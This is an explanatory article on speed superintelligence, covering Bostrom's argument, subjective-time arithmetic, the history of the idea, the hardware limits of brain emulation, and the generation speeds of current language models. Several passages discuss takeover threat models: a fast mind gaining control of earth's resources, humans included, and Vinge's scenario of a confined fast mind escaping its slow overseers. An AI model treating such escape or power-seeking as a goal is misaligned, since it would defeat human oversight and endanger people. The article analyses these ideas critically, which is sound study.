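# Speed superintelligence: fast digital minds in a slow physical world

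## What is speed superintelligence, and what does Bostrom's argument say?

Speed superintelligence is a hypothetical system that can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014). To such a mind, the objects and people around it would seem slow. A falling cup would seem to hang in the air, and a reply to an email would seem to take months or years. Bostrom used this difference in speed to infer what the mind would choose to work on and what kind of limbs it would want. Other writers have gone further and debated how much power it could gain.

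Bostrom defines a superintelligence in general as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". In *Letter from Utopia*, Fitch begins an interview with Bostrom from this definition. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it exceeds humans in only one domain.

In chapter 3 of the book, Bostrom describes three forms of superintelligence. Speed superintelligence is the simplest, and EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence*, an entry in the wiki of an online discussion site, defines it almost exactly as above. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, according to EA Forum contributors, vastly exceeds that of any current system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind but thinks better, according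 to EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*, much as people think better than other animals. *Superintelligence 5*, a post from an online reading group on the book, compares the three forms to ways a baker can improve, which are baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones. Bostrom thinks that any of the three forms could in time produce the other two, so they differ more in what they do well at first than in what they could eventually achieve.

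### Emulated brains, and why speed differs from numbers

Bostrom's simplest example of a speed superintelligence is a whole brain emulation on fast hardware. This is software that reproduces how a particular brain works closely enough to behave as that brain would. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009), a short essay with the same title as his later book, sketches how someone might make one. Technicians would slice and scan a brain, software would turn the images into a three-dimensional map of the neurons and their connections, and a powerful enough computer would simulate the mapped network, using models of how each basic element behaves. Nobody has done this for a human brain.

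A brain emulation is a simple example because it avoids the hard question of how to make a machine intelligent. The emulation copies a brain that is already intelligent, and a faster computer runs the same program in less time, which speeds up every faculty by the same factor. A system with a different design might read ten thousand times faster than a person but plan only three times faster, so a single figure for its speed would not be very informative.

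A thousandfold speedup also differs from a thousand extra minds. Some work is serial, so each step must wait for the one before, as in a proof where each line depends on earlier lines. Other work is parallel, meaning many workers can do the steps at the same time. A thousand examiners can mark a thousand scripts in the time one examiner needs for one. A mind that thinks a thousand times faster finishes both jobs a thousand times sooner, since it can mark the scripts one after another. A thousand ordinary minds can mark the scripts just as quickly, but they finish the proof hardly any sooner than one ordinary mind would.

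The reading group's post applies this to finding a fact on the internet. A person working ten times faster would find it ten times faster, while ten people searching in parallel would be only a little faster than one. The post infers that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can, and at least as well, except that groups often have the advantage of members with different knowledge and approaches. Even then, a single fast mind could try varied approaches in turn. The post also remarks that the things most like collective intelligences today (companies, governments, academic fields) move slowly compared with the people in them.

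Brains lack serial speed more than anything else. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces an excerpt from the book in which Bostrom puts a neuron's peak rate at about 200 operations per second, some ten million times below the clock rate of a microprocessor. Anything a brain does in under a second can therefore use not much more than a hundred sequential steps, and perhaps only a few dozen. The brain compensates by doing an enormous number of things at once, which works well for recognising a face but badly for a long calculation in which each step depends on the last.

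### Subjective time

The speedup factor, s, is the number of times faster than a human brain a mind runs. It converts clock time, as an ordinary clock in the physical world measures it, into subjective time:

subjective time = s × clock time

The table below applies the formula to four values of s, assuming that the mind runs without a break and a night lasts eight hours.

| Speedup factor (s) | One second becomes | One night becomes | One year becomes |
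|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | 3.3 days | 10 years |
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | 11 months | 1,000 years |
| 10,000 | 2.8 hours | 9 years | 10,000 years |
| 1,000,000 | 11.6 days | 913 years | 1,000,000 years |

The word "subjective" can be slightly misleading. In this argument, subjective time means the amount of human-equivalent thinking that fits into an interval, whether or not the system feels time pass or feels anything at all. If an emulation with no inner life did a year's worth of engineering overnight, the engineering would be just as real, and the people who came in the next morning would be just as far behind. Bostrom's illustrations are vivid because they invite the reader to imagine being the fast mind, but the argument doesn't require that mind to be conscious, only to do more thinking per second.

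To a fast mind, everything outside appears to slow down. This apparent time dilation has nothing to do with relativity. The post *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* illustrates this with light, which has the same speed for every physical observer but covers less distance per subjective second the faster the observer thinks. At s = 1,000,000, light covers about 300 metres in a subjective second, slower than sound in air. Apparent speeds shrink by a factor of s and apparent accelerations by a factor of s², because acceleration is distance divided by time squared. A mind at s = 10,000 would see objects fall as though gravity were a hundred million times weaker.

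We can use the formula to check two of Bostrom's illustrations, which Milan quotes in *On the potential of superfast minds*. Bostrom writes that an emulation running at ten thousand times human speed could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. A person who reads 250 words a minute needs 400 minutes for a book of 100,000 words, and 400 minutes divided by 10,000 is 2.4 seconds, which matches Bostrom's claim. An afternoon of four hours contains 40,000 subjective hours. A doctoral student who works 2,000 hours a year for four years puts in 8,000, so the afternoon leaves ample time for rest, which a faithful copy of a human brain might well need. But the thesis would have to consist of reading, thinking and writing, because a thesis on how mice age would still take as long as the mice take to age.

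Bostrom claims that a mind sped up a millionfold would do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. Eight hours at that speed equal 913 years of round-the-clock work, which is close to his figure, or 4,000 human working years of 2,000 hours each.

The last illustration is the most famous and the least accurate. A friend drops a teacup, and a mind at s = 10,000 watches it sink towards the carpet "over the course of several hours". An object takes a time of √(2h/g) to fall from a height h, where g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. A fall of one metre therefore takes 0.45 seconds, or about 75 subjective minutes. For the fall to last three subjective hours, the cup would have to drop from almost six metres, or the mind would have to run at about 24,000 times human speed. Bostrom's figure is too high by a factor of two or three, but the error doesn't affect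 his argument, because the cup would still land at less than half a millimetre per subjective second.

A smaller detail in the same passage is more useful for the argument. The fast mind orders a replacement while the cup falls. Ordering only requires sending a message, which could plausibly happen before the cup lands. But if the new cup arrives the next day, the mind at s = 10,000 waits 27 subjective years for it.

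### The argument in steps

Bostrom makes his case in a paragraph or so, and it helps to separate the claims in it:

1. Digital hardware could run a human-level mind at a large s.
2. Physical processes outside the mind do not speed up with it.
3. Slow interactions therefore cost the mind more, counted in subjective time, and so it would prefer to work with digital objects (software, data, simulations), which respond at the speed of computers.
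4. Smaller limbs move faster, so the mind could also act on matter, through nanoscale manipulators.

A nanoscale manipulator is a device that grips, moves or joins matter and is about one to a few hundred billionths of a metre in size.

The opening claim is about engineering, and evidence on chips and brains can settle how large s might be. Bostrom had already written in the 2009 essay that an artificial neuron could operate a million times faster than a biological one, but that does not by itself give the speed of a whole mind. The claim that the outside world keeps its pace is close to a truism. It is weaker than it may seem, because although thinking faster cannot make a given process run faster, a clever enough mind could replace a slow process with a quicker one.

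The claim about digital objects compares ways of reaching the same goal, and "prefer" need not imply taste. For example, a mind might be able to reach a goal either by editing a program or by building a prototype. The larger s is, the more thinking the mind forgoes while the prototype is built, and the stronger its reason to choose the program. The comparison doesn't apply when there is only one route. A mind that wants a forest has to wait for trees to grow. Anders Sandberg draws the underlying distinction in a paper on the physical limits of computing. A being made of information can act on timescales limited only by the computer it runs on, whereas a physical being has a timescale set by its size and composition.

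If size sets the pace of a physical thing, shrinking it should make it faster. A structure's characteristic frequency, the rate at which it naturally vibrates or can repeat a movement, rises as the structure gets smaller. Foresight Institute's *Looking Forward*, a chapter from a popular book on nanotechnology, describes an imagined automated factory that is a million times smaller than a normal one and works a million times faster. A robot arm a million times shorter has a millionth of the distance to cover, so if its tip moves at the same speed, it finishes each stroke in a millionth of the time.

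Preferring digital work and using tiny manipulators are alternative ways for a fast mind to cope with a slow physical world. The better small machines could keep up with the mind, the less reason it would have to stay with digital work. If such machines prove impossible or very hard to get, the mind would have a stronger reason to prefer digital work and would be less able to act on the physical world. *Superintelligence 5* paraphrases the passage with a hedge, saying that the mind might cope with the slowness *partially*, by being very tiny or virtual.

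The four steps do not imply that a speed superintelligence would be dangerous, or even influential. A mind could satisfy all four and spend its subjective millennia proving theorems on a server that somebody else owns. Threat models, which are accounts of how a particular harm could come about, add a step in which the speed advantage turns into power over the physical world. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a premise-by-premise reconstruction of the book's main argument on a website of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, includes such a premise. The premise is that a "seed" superintelligence, an early system able to improve itself, has the cognitive and physical means to bring any resources on earth under its control, humans included. The reconstruction correctly cites chapter 6 for this premise, since the book's passage on speed does not supply it.

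Speed gives a mind power only if at least three other things are also true. The mind must get its first physical tools, which people or ordinary slow machines will have to make. Its experiments must not take so long that the waiting cancels the advantage of thinking fast. And the people around it must fail to notice, or fail to act, during the clock time that all this takes. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book on AI risk, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares refer to their case that machine superintelligences could probably think at least 10,000 times faster than humans on existing hardware. They accept that such systems would have to spend some time on physical tests, but judge that the overall slowdown would probably not hinder them much. Their scenario depends heavily on this judgement, which is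 more about laboratories than about minds.

### Where the idea came from

The earliest precursor of the argument, published by the British statistician I. J. Good in 1965, hardly mentions speed. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. He reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine would design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Twenty years later Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of machine learning, modelled what happens when machines join the researchers who improve machines, and found conditions under which progress becomes infinite at a finite date. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) added the physical side, describing molecular-scale machinery alongside automated engineers that would think about a million times faster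 than human ones.

The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge then named the fast mind "weak superhumanity" in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). He used the idea to argue against Drexler, who held that people could keep superhuman machines confined and examine their results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine that masters who think a million times more slowly have locked them in a house. He thought it obvious that the readers would find a way out over some years of their own time. He guessed that a weakly superhuman entity would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time, though three weeks at that speed is about 57,000 subjective years. He also thought speed was the less interesting kind of superhumanity, and doubted that a dog's mind running very fast would reach any human insight.

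Vinge also compared the speed of thought with the speed of evolution. Animals adapt at the pace of natural selection, he wrote, while people run "what-ifs" in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. On this view, human history is already a case of fast thinking in a slow world, and machines that ran the what-ifs faster still would bring a similar jump in speed. The analogy is suggestive, but people needed a very long period of hands-on work, as well as thought, to get from the first what-if to the steam engine.

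Yudkowsky (2001) gave the version with the most arithmetic in *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, a revision of a 1996 essay. He started from the rule of thumb that computing speed doubles every two years and asked what happens once AIs running on those computers do the research. In the next step, which Papworth (2005) reproduces in the blog post *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, doubling every two years becomes doubling every two years *of work*, and then every two *subjective* years of work.

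Suppose that the AIs begin at human speed, s = 1. The first doubling takes two years of clock time. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. The total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

and after each doubling the speedup is s = 4/(4 − t), where t is the number of years since the start. On this formula s passes 1,000 about a day and a half before the end of the fourth year and a million about two minutes before it. Then it becomes infinite, which of course nothing does.

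The argument is weak because it treats all the work in each doubling as something that speeds up. Designing a chip is largely thought, but making one involves factories, furnaces and test runs, which do not speed up. Let f be the number of years of such physical work in each two-year doubling. A doubling then takes f + (2 − f)/s years. As s grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and f stays the same. If six months of every doubling are physical, the doubling time falls from two years towards six months, but never goes below six months. That would still be very fast progress by any historical standard, but it is ordinary exponential growth, with no date at which speed becomes infinite.

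In a later post, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky imagined engineers at the chip maker Intel having to use computers from 1998, or being able to use sealed ones from 2018. He thought it badly wrong to suppose that the old computers would slow progress to its 1998 rate. The doubling argument concerns researchers who themselves run on the chips, whereas engineers with faster tools still think at human speed, so the thought experiment does not refute it. It does show that one can infer little about the rate of progress from the speed of the computers that engineers use.

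Bostrom had worked out most of the argument by 1998. In *Singularity*, a message to a mailing list, Bostrom (1998) set out what he called the nanotech-uploading argument. Humanity first gets a general assembler, a machine that can build almost anything molecule by molecule. People use it to scan human brains into software and to build computers that can run them at high speed. Drexler had sketched a mechanical computer the size of a sugar cube with a million times the processing power of a brain. On such hardware, Bostrom wrote, each upload would live through more than two thousand subjective years in a day (a million days is about 2,700 years). The uploads could also "control a molecular lab at molecular speeds", so they would not have to wait for humans to run trial-and-error tests. They would build larger computers, then machines to gather more raw materials, all within 24 hours.

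In that message, the assembler exists before the fast minds do, so they have fast manipulators from the start and can readily turn their speed into physical power. In the 2014 book, small manipulators are something a fast mind could use. In Yudkowsky and Soares's account, the machine has to invent the technology itself and see it through physical tests. A mind in that position starts with no fast manipulators and depends on ordinary laboratories, suppliers and couriers, all working at s = 1, for its first physical tools.

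## How much faster than a brain could a digital mind run?

Bostrom's case for a large speedup starts by comparing the components of brains and computers. A processor's clock rate is ten million times a neuron's peak firing rate. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 120 metres per second, while light travels at 300 million metres per second, 2.5 million times as fast.

Neither ratio measures how much faster a mind would run, because a processor core performs only a few additions or multiplications in one clock cycle, while a neuron combines signals from thousands of synapses, its junctions with other neurons. All 86 billion neurons of a human brain do this at once. A computer has far fewer cores, so each core must simulate many neurons in turn before simulated time can advance.

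In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated a network as large as a human brain, with 86 billion simplified neurons and 100 trillion synapses, on 11.2 million cores of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. Each core had a queue of about 7,700 neurons and nine million synapses to process.

### The cycle budget

Suppose that a computer needs k clock cycles to simulate one millisecond of brain activity, and that its clock runs at f cycles per second. The simulated millisecond then takes k/f seconds, so the speedup factor is

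s = f × 0.001 / k

A 1 GHz clock (a billion cycles per second) ticks a million times in a millisecond. If simulating a millisecond of brain activity takes all of those ticks, k is a million and the mind runs at human speed. If it takes 1,000 ticks, k is 1,000 and the mind runs a thousand times faster than a brain. The millionfold speedup that Drexler and Vinge imagined requires k = 1 at this clock rate, so the computer must simulate a full millisecond of brain activity in a single tick.

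On LineShine, if a core spent one cycle on each of its 7,700 neurons, k would be 7,700 and s would be about 130 at 1 GHz. Vector instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once, could raise s. But simulating a neuron takes far more than one cycle, and simulating its synapses takes additional cycles.

More cores would let more steps run at once, but some steps would still have to wait for others. *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018) illustrates this with addition. One processor needs about N steps to add N numbers. N processors can add all the pairs at the same time, then pairs of the resulting sums, and so on, finishing in about log₂ N rounds. A neuron with 8,000 inputs would therefore need 13 rounds, even with unlimited hardware. Fetching the inputs, comparing the total with the firing threshold and sending out a signal might bring k to 20, which gives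 s = 50,000 at 1 GHz. A design that added only the inputs active in that millisecond could need fewer steps, but an ordinary digital processor probably couldn't reach k = 1, because it does arithmetic in steps.

Memory is a tighter constraint today. Whenever a neuron fires, the computer has to look up which neurons receive the signal and how strongly. Suppose each synapse takes four bytes and neurons fire once a second on average. To simulate one second of a network with 100 trillion synapses, the computer then has to read 400 terabytes. The fast memory in the part of LineShine that Feng and colleagues used can deliver about 147,000 terabytes per second, so s could not exceed about 370 even if the machine wasted no bandwidth. It wastes a lot, because each neuron's targets are scattered across memory. The simulation sustained 24.44 quadrillion arithmetic operations per second, about 1% of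 those processors' peak, partly because delivering signals takes little arithmetic.

Communication between chips adds a further delay. A message takes 1.07 microseconds to make a single hop between two of LineShine's nodes (the separate computers that make up the machine). If the nodes had to exchange signals once per simulated millisecond, each simulated millisecond would take at least 1.07 microseconds, and s could not exceed about 935. Many connections in a brain take longer than a millisecond to carry a signal, so some messages can take longer than a simulated millisecond to arrive. Feng and colleagues use this extra time by sending messages early, while the processors calculate. They also bundle messages, because the average one is only 357 bytes and network links work efficiently only with packets of several thousand bytes.

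A much smaller simulation has come closer to its limits. In *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) simulated the network under one square millimetre of cortex, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. On four Graphcore chips, which place memory beside each core, the simulation ran 22.7 times faster than biology, a record for this standard test network. Each simulated step of 0.1 milliseconds took about 4.4 microseconds, or 4,400 to 8,800 cycles on chips that run at 1 to 2 GHz. Ten steps make a simulated millisecond, so k is between 44,000 and 88,000.

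The average thread (a stream of instructions on a core) had fewer than three active synapses to process in each of those steps. Most of the time was spent gathering, exchanging and delivering signals, and the smallest share went to updating the neurons. The busiest thread had between 5 and 14 times the average load, depending on how the programmers divided up the network, and the others had to wait for it.

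All of this applies to machines that imitate a brain millisecond by millisecond. The formula cannot give the speed of other kinds of AI, such as language models, because they don't reproduce a brain's activity step by step. An emulation could run faster than the formula predicts if someone found a way to calculate the result of many milliseconds without computing each one, which would push k below 1. Nobody knows whether brains allow such shortcuts.

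### How fast brain simulations run

Researchers have simulated small networks of neurons quickly and large ones slowly. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) lists several of the large ones. Japan's K computer took more than 40 minutes to simulate one second of brain activity in a network of 1.86 billion neurons. An earlier program, C2, took ten seconds to simulate one second of activity in eight million neurons, about as many as in a mouse's cortex.

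In 2025 a Japanese and American team simulated a mouse cortex in much more detail on Fugaku, the K computer's successor. The model has almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions, according to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025). C2 used simple neurons, whereas the Fugaku team divided each neuron into hundreds of compartments to capture what happens along its branches. Simulating one second of activity took up to 32 seconds. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, who co-led the project, told GeekWire that simulations with this much detail often run thousands of times slower than real time, even much smaller ones.

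The extra detail required much more hardware. C2 ran on 4,096 processors, while the mouse cortex simulation used 145,728 of Fugaku's nodes and still ran about three times slower relative to biology. If a faithful emulation needs that much detail, k will be far higher than simulations with simple neurons suggest.

Simulations of the small test network have become faster quickly but unevenly. Schöfmann and colleagues list the best results on each kind of hardware. A purpose-built machine called SpiNNaker reached real time in 2019, conventional processors reached about twice real time in 2022, and a graphics card reached nearly four times real time in 2023. That same year, a cluster of reprogrammable chips reached about 20 times real time, and the 2026 record is only 11% faster. Neuroscientists would like a 100-fold speedup because learning can take hours or days of brain time and they want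 to run many versions of each experiment.

The only hardware that has reached speedups in the thousands uses analog circuits. In the BrainScaleS chips from Heidelberg University, the circuits' voltages obey roughly the same equations as the voltages across neurons' membranes. *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop* (2017) explains that the designers chose electrical components that respond much faster than biological ones, which makes the first-generation system 10,000 times faster than biology. Currents from many synapses add up in a wire, and the circuits do not calculate a neuron's behaviour step by step, so they have no k.

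The drawback is that every simulated neuron needs its own circuit. A digital core can simulate thousands of neurons in turn, but an analog circuit runs continuously and cannot switch between them. Heinemann and Schemmel (2026) point out in *A Unified Interconnection Network for Chiplet-Based Scaling of the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System* that the number of physical circuits therefore limits the size of the network. A second-generation BrainScaleS chip has 512 neurons and 131,072 synapses. Matching the human brain's synapse count alone would require about 760 million of these chips.

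Connecting even a few of these chips is difficult at this speed. Ilmberger and Schemmel (2025), in *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system*, measured delays of 0.9 to 1.3 microseconds between chips. At s = 1,000, that is about one millisecond of brain time, roughly a tenth of the time a neuron's membrane typically takes to respond. At s = 10,000, the delay would last about as long as the response, and the network would no longer behave like the biological one. The chips can run somewhat slower if the delay causes problems. Heinemann and Schemmel have designed a direct link that takes 16 nanoseconds per hop in simulation, which would allow much higher speeds.

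The table compares these results. The figures for the first-generation BrainScaleS system come from *Low-Power Neuromorphic Hardware for Signal Processing Applications* (2019).

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Speed relative to biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| K computer | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | about 2,500 times slower |
| C2, mouse-sized network | 8 million | about 50 billion | 10 times slower |
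| Fugaku, detailed mouse cortex | almost 10 million | 26 billion | up to 32 times slower |
| Four Graphcore chips | 77,000 | 300 million | 22.7 times faster |
| BrainScaleS, first generation, one wafer | up to 180,000 | 40 million | 1,000 to 10,000 times faster |
| BrainScaleS-2, one chip | 512 | 131,072 | about 1,000 times faster |

CerebroSim is missing because Feng and colleagues report how well their program uses the hardware but not how fast it runs relative to a brain.

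None of these systems is a mind, or even an emulation of a small brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model a simulation if it matches a system's outputs, and an emulation only if it does so by reproducing the causes inside the system, at some chosen level of detail. Most large models leave out neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond. The Fugaku and CerebroSim models also leave out plasticity, the changes in synapses through which brains learn.

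Leaving out plasticity can make a simulation much easier to run. The synapses in CerebroSim are random and never change, so the program can save memory by regenerating them from a random seed whenever it needs them. In a test on part of the network, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22% of the original. An emulation of a particular person couldn't do this, because the person's memories would lie in the exact pattern of synapses. The computer would have to store all the synapses and update them as the person learned.

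Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that memory capacity and the connections between chips now limit simulations of mammalian brains more than processing power does. They consider the shortage of biological data a more fundamental limitation. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human brain emulation a few decades away. Hardware will presumably be better by then, so today's simulation speeds are a poor guide to how fast the first emulation would run.

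### Switching, light and heat

Sandberg estimates that computers made of ordinary molecules could perform at most about 10¹⁵ switching operations per second, roughly 100,000 times the rate of current computers. Above that limit, each operation involves more energy than the chemical bonds can withstand, and the computer begins to fall apart. With a clock at the limit and k = 1,000, the formula gives s = 1,000,000,000.

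But a fast mind also has to be small, because its parts need to exchange signals. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond. At s = 1,000,000, one millisecond of brain time lasts a nanosecond, so two parts that must influence each other within that millisecond can be at most 30 centimetres apart. At s = 1,000, the limit is 300 metres, which is enough for a large data centre. At s = 1,000,000,000, it is 0.3 millimetres. Real signals lose time in switches and usually travel more slowly than light in a vacuum, which shortens these distances. But connections that take ten milliseconds in a brain could be ten times longer.

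Heat is harder to deal with. A computer that simulates the same brain activity in a thousandth of the time uses at least a thousand times as much power, unless it becomes more efficient. Schöfmann and colleagues measured about 13 billionths of a joule for each signal delivered to a synapse. If a human brain delivers 100 trillion such signals a second, their hardware would need 1.3 megawatts to simulate it at human speed, and 1.3 gigawatts, the output of a large nuclear reactor, at s = 1,000. At s = 1,000,000 it would need more than a third of the electricity the world generates. These figures are crude extrapolations from a small, simple network, and a larger one would use additional energy for communication.

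Far better efficiency is possible, since a human brain runs on about 20 watts. With hardware that efficient, a mind would need 20 kilowatts at s = 1,000 and 20 megawatts at s = 1,000,000. At the higher speed, hardware packed into a sphere 30 centimetres across would give off slightly more heat per square metre than the surface of the sun. In a sphere three metres across, which the slower connections might allow, that figure would be a hundred times lower, comparable to that of a hot computer chip. Coolant could also flow through the inside. A millionfold speedup would therefore be an extreme engineering problem, but heat does not clearly rule it out.

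Heat becomes prohibitive well before molecular switching reaches its limit. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a minimum known as Landauer's limit. If each signal to a synapse involves a thousand erasures, even a perfectly efficient computer the size of a grain of sand would release about 290 kilowatts at a billionfold speedup (s = 1,000,000,000), enough to vaporise it. Landauer's limit applies only to erasure, so computers that never erase anything could in principle avoid it, but no one has built one that could run a mind.

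### One fast mind or many slow copies

The owner of hardware that could run a mind at high speed may prefer to run more minds at a lower speed instead. In *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about an economy of brain emulations, the economist Robin Hanson argues that the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed over a wide range. A brain does so many things at once that a set of processors can either split the work of simulating one brain quickly or take turns simulating several more slowly. An hour of subjective time therefore costs about the same at any speed in that range, and hardware that can run one mind at s = 1,000 could instead run a thousand minds at human speed.

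CerebroSim provides a good test of this reasoning. The human-sized network needs at least 4,608 nodes, because it doesn't fit in the memory of fewer. When Feng and colleagues spread it over 18,432 nodes, four times as many, it kept 94% of the ideal gain and ran about 3.8 times faster. Someone with 18,432 nodes could therefore run either four copies or one copy almost four times as fast, and would get nearly the same amount of simulated brain activity either way.

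Speed stops rising in proportion to the hardware once communication takes up too much of the time. For a network half the size, doubling the nodes from 9,216 to 18,432 raised the speed by only about half. The small network on Graphcore chips reached that point much earlier. When Schöfmann and colleagues used eight chips instead of four, the speed fell from 22.7 to at most 15.6 times real time, because the chips spent more time exchanging signals. Eight chips could instead run two copies on four chips each, producing almost three times as much simulated activity in total as one copy spread over all eight. Raising the clock rate usually reduces efficiency too, because it requires a higher voltage and so more energy per operation.

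Memory, by contrast, favors one fast mind over many slow copies, because each copy needs storage for its own set of synapses. All 22,680 nodes of LineShine could hold four copies of the human-sized network, and running them more slowly would not make room for a thousand. Copies of the same mind could share some of their storage at first, but less and less as they learned different things.

The choice between speed and copies also depends on the hardware. A digital computer can run one mind quickly for an hour and then divide the same processors among several slower ones, as long as they all fit into memory. On analog chips such as BrainScaleS, each circuit permanently serves as one neuron, so slowing the chip down frees no circuits for a second mind. The owner might as well run such a chip as fast as the delays between chips allow.

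## How fast do AI systems work today, compared with people?

Language models already write programs, answer questions and operate computers, so we can time them. Nobody can yet do this with a human brain emulation. A model's speed depends on how quickly it produces text and how much text it needs to finish a job.

### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce a token, the model passes the text so far through a stack of layers, from several dozen to more than a hundred in large models, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. A program then picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

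The chips can read a prompt quickly because all its tokens already exist and can be processed at the same time. They write the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. Finn's *How fast can an LLM go?* gives an example in which reading the input takes 37 milliseconds and writing each new token takes about 13. An answer of 1,024 tokens takes about 13 seconds, nearly all of it spent writing. Reading can still become slow when the prompt is very long. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the wait for the first token grew faster than the prompt's length in two of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models.

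Reasoning models write out their working, often thousands of tokens, before they answer. Each step builds on earlier ones, so the reasoning is serial. The calculation behind a single token is highly parallel, but the number of layers limits how many steps it can take in sequence, a limit similar to the one Bostrom described in brains. To follow a longer chain of reasoning, a language model usually has to write down intermediate results and read them back.

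Mercury 2, a diffusion model from the company Inception, is one exception. It drafts many tokens together and then refines them over several rounds. The rounds still have to happen one after another, but there are fewer rounds than tokens.

### Tokens per second

A token is about three quarters of an English word, so a model that generates 100 tokens a second writes about 4,500 words a minute. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, read at 250 and type at 40, so the model writes about 30 times faster than people speak, 18 times faster than they read and over 100 times faster than they type.

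The strongest models of 2026 are somewhat slower than that. In *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Sonnet 5*, the independent benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis lists 52 tokens a second for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting and 79 for Anthropic's smaller Claude Sonnet 5. The firm's *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5* lists 66 for Claude Fable 5.1. These readings vary with the date and server load. Artificial Analysis' Korean-language page, *GPT-6 Astra (Max) 지능, 성능 및 가격 분석*, lists Astra at 71 tokens a second, over a third faster than the other reading. Newer models have not changed these speeds much. Anthropic claims that Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, is up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

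Smaller models and specialised chips are far faster. In July 2026, Mercury 2 led Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* at 939 tokens a second, more than twice the speed of the runner-up. The chip maker Cerebras ran Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, at 981 tokens a second. *Cerebras Systems Unveils Groundbreaking AI Performance Benchmark* (Miller, 2026) attributes that figure to Artificial Analysis and reports that it was 6.7 times the speed of the best provider using graphics processors and 23 times the average. The same model can therefore write at about 43, 146 or 981 tokens a second, depending on the provider and hardware.

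The fastest system here is a chip from the start-up Taalas, which runs the small model Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens a second. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, says this is so fast that a video of the demonstration would look more like a screenshot. The chip is built for that one model, which dates from July 2024 and is much weaker than the frontier models of 2026.

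| Model | Tokens per second | Words per minute | Compared with speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (maximum effort) | 52 | 2,300 | 16 times faster |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum effort) | 66 | 3,000 | 20 times faster |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (maximum effort) | 79 | 3,600 | 24 times faster |
| Mercury 2 | 939 | 42,000 | 280 times faster |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras chips | 981 | 44,000 | 290 times faster |
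| Llama 3.1 8B on a Taalas chip | 17,000 | 765,000 | 5,100 times faster |

### What limits a single stream

Before a chip can calculate a token, it has to read from memory the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* gives the example of Nvidia's H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory and can read 3.3 terabytes a second. Reading all of it takes 24 milliseconds, so a model that fills the memory can produce at most about 42 tokens a second, however fast the chip does arithmetic.

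Splitting the model across more chips shortens this step, because each chip reads a smaller share. But the chips then have to combine their results several times for every token. On a standard machine with eight H100s, each exchange takes at least 30 microseconds, even for a single byte. If a model has 100 layers and the chips combine results twice in each, the exchanges alone take at least 6 milliseconds per token, which limits the speed to about 167 tokens a second. As in the brain simulations on LineShine, the messages are small, so the fixed delay matters more than the capacity of the links.

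Epoch AI calculates that without this delay, providers could use more chips to quadruple the speed each time they doubled the cost per token. Because of the delay, speed is roughly proportional to the cube root of memory bandwidth and inversely proportional to the square root of the model's size. A tenfold increase in speed would therefore require a thousand times the memory bandwidth or a model one-hundredth the size. Epoch AI offers this rule only for rough comparisons on ordinary hardware, but it helps explain why the fastest systems use unusual designs. At 17,000 tokens a second, each token takes 59 microseconds, less time than two of those exchanges between H100s.

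Software can also increase speed. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once. It can do this because checking text, like reading it, can be done in parallel. The large model keeps the guesses up to the first mistake. Epoch AI finds that this can double the speed without raising costs or making the answers worse.

Providers also choose to run models more slowly than they could. Once a chip has fetched some weights, it can use them for many users' requests before fetching the next ones. Processing more requests together in a larger batch makes each token cheaper but usually slows each response. SemiAnalysis' *Latency* notes that a provider may need smaller batches to give quick responses. A few years ago, providers considered 10 tokens a second fast enough, because that roughly kept up with a human reader. But nobody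 reads most of what a model writes during a long task, so generating it slowly only delays the result.

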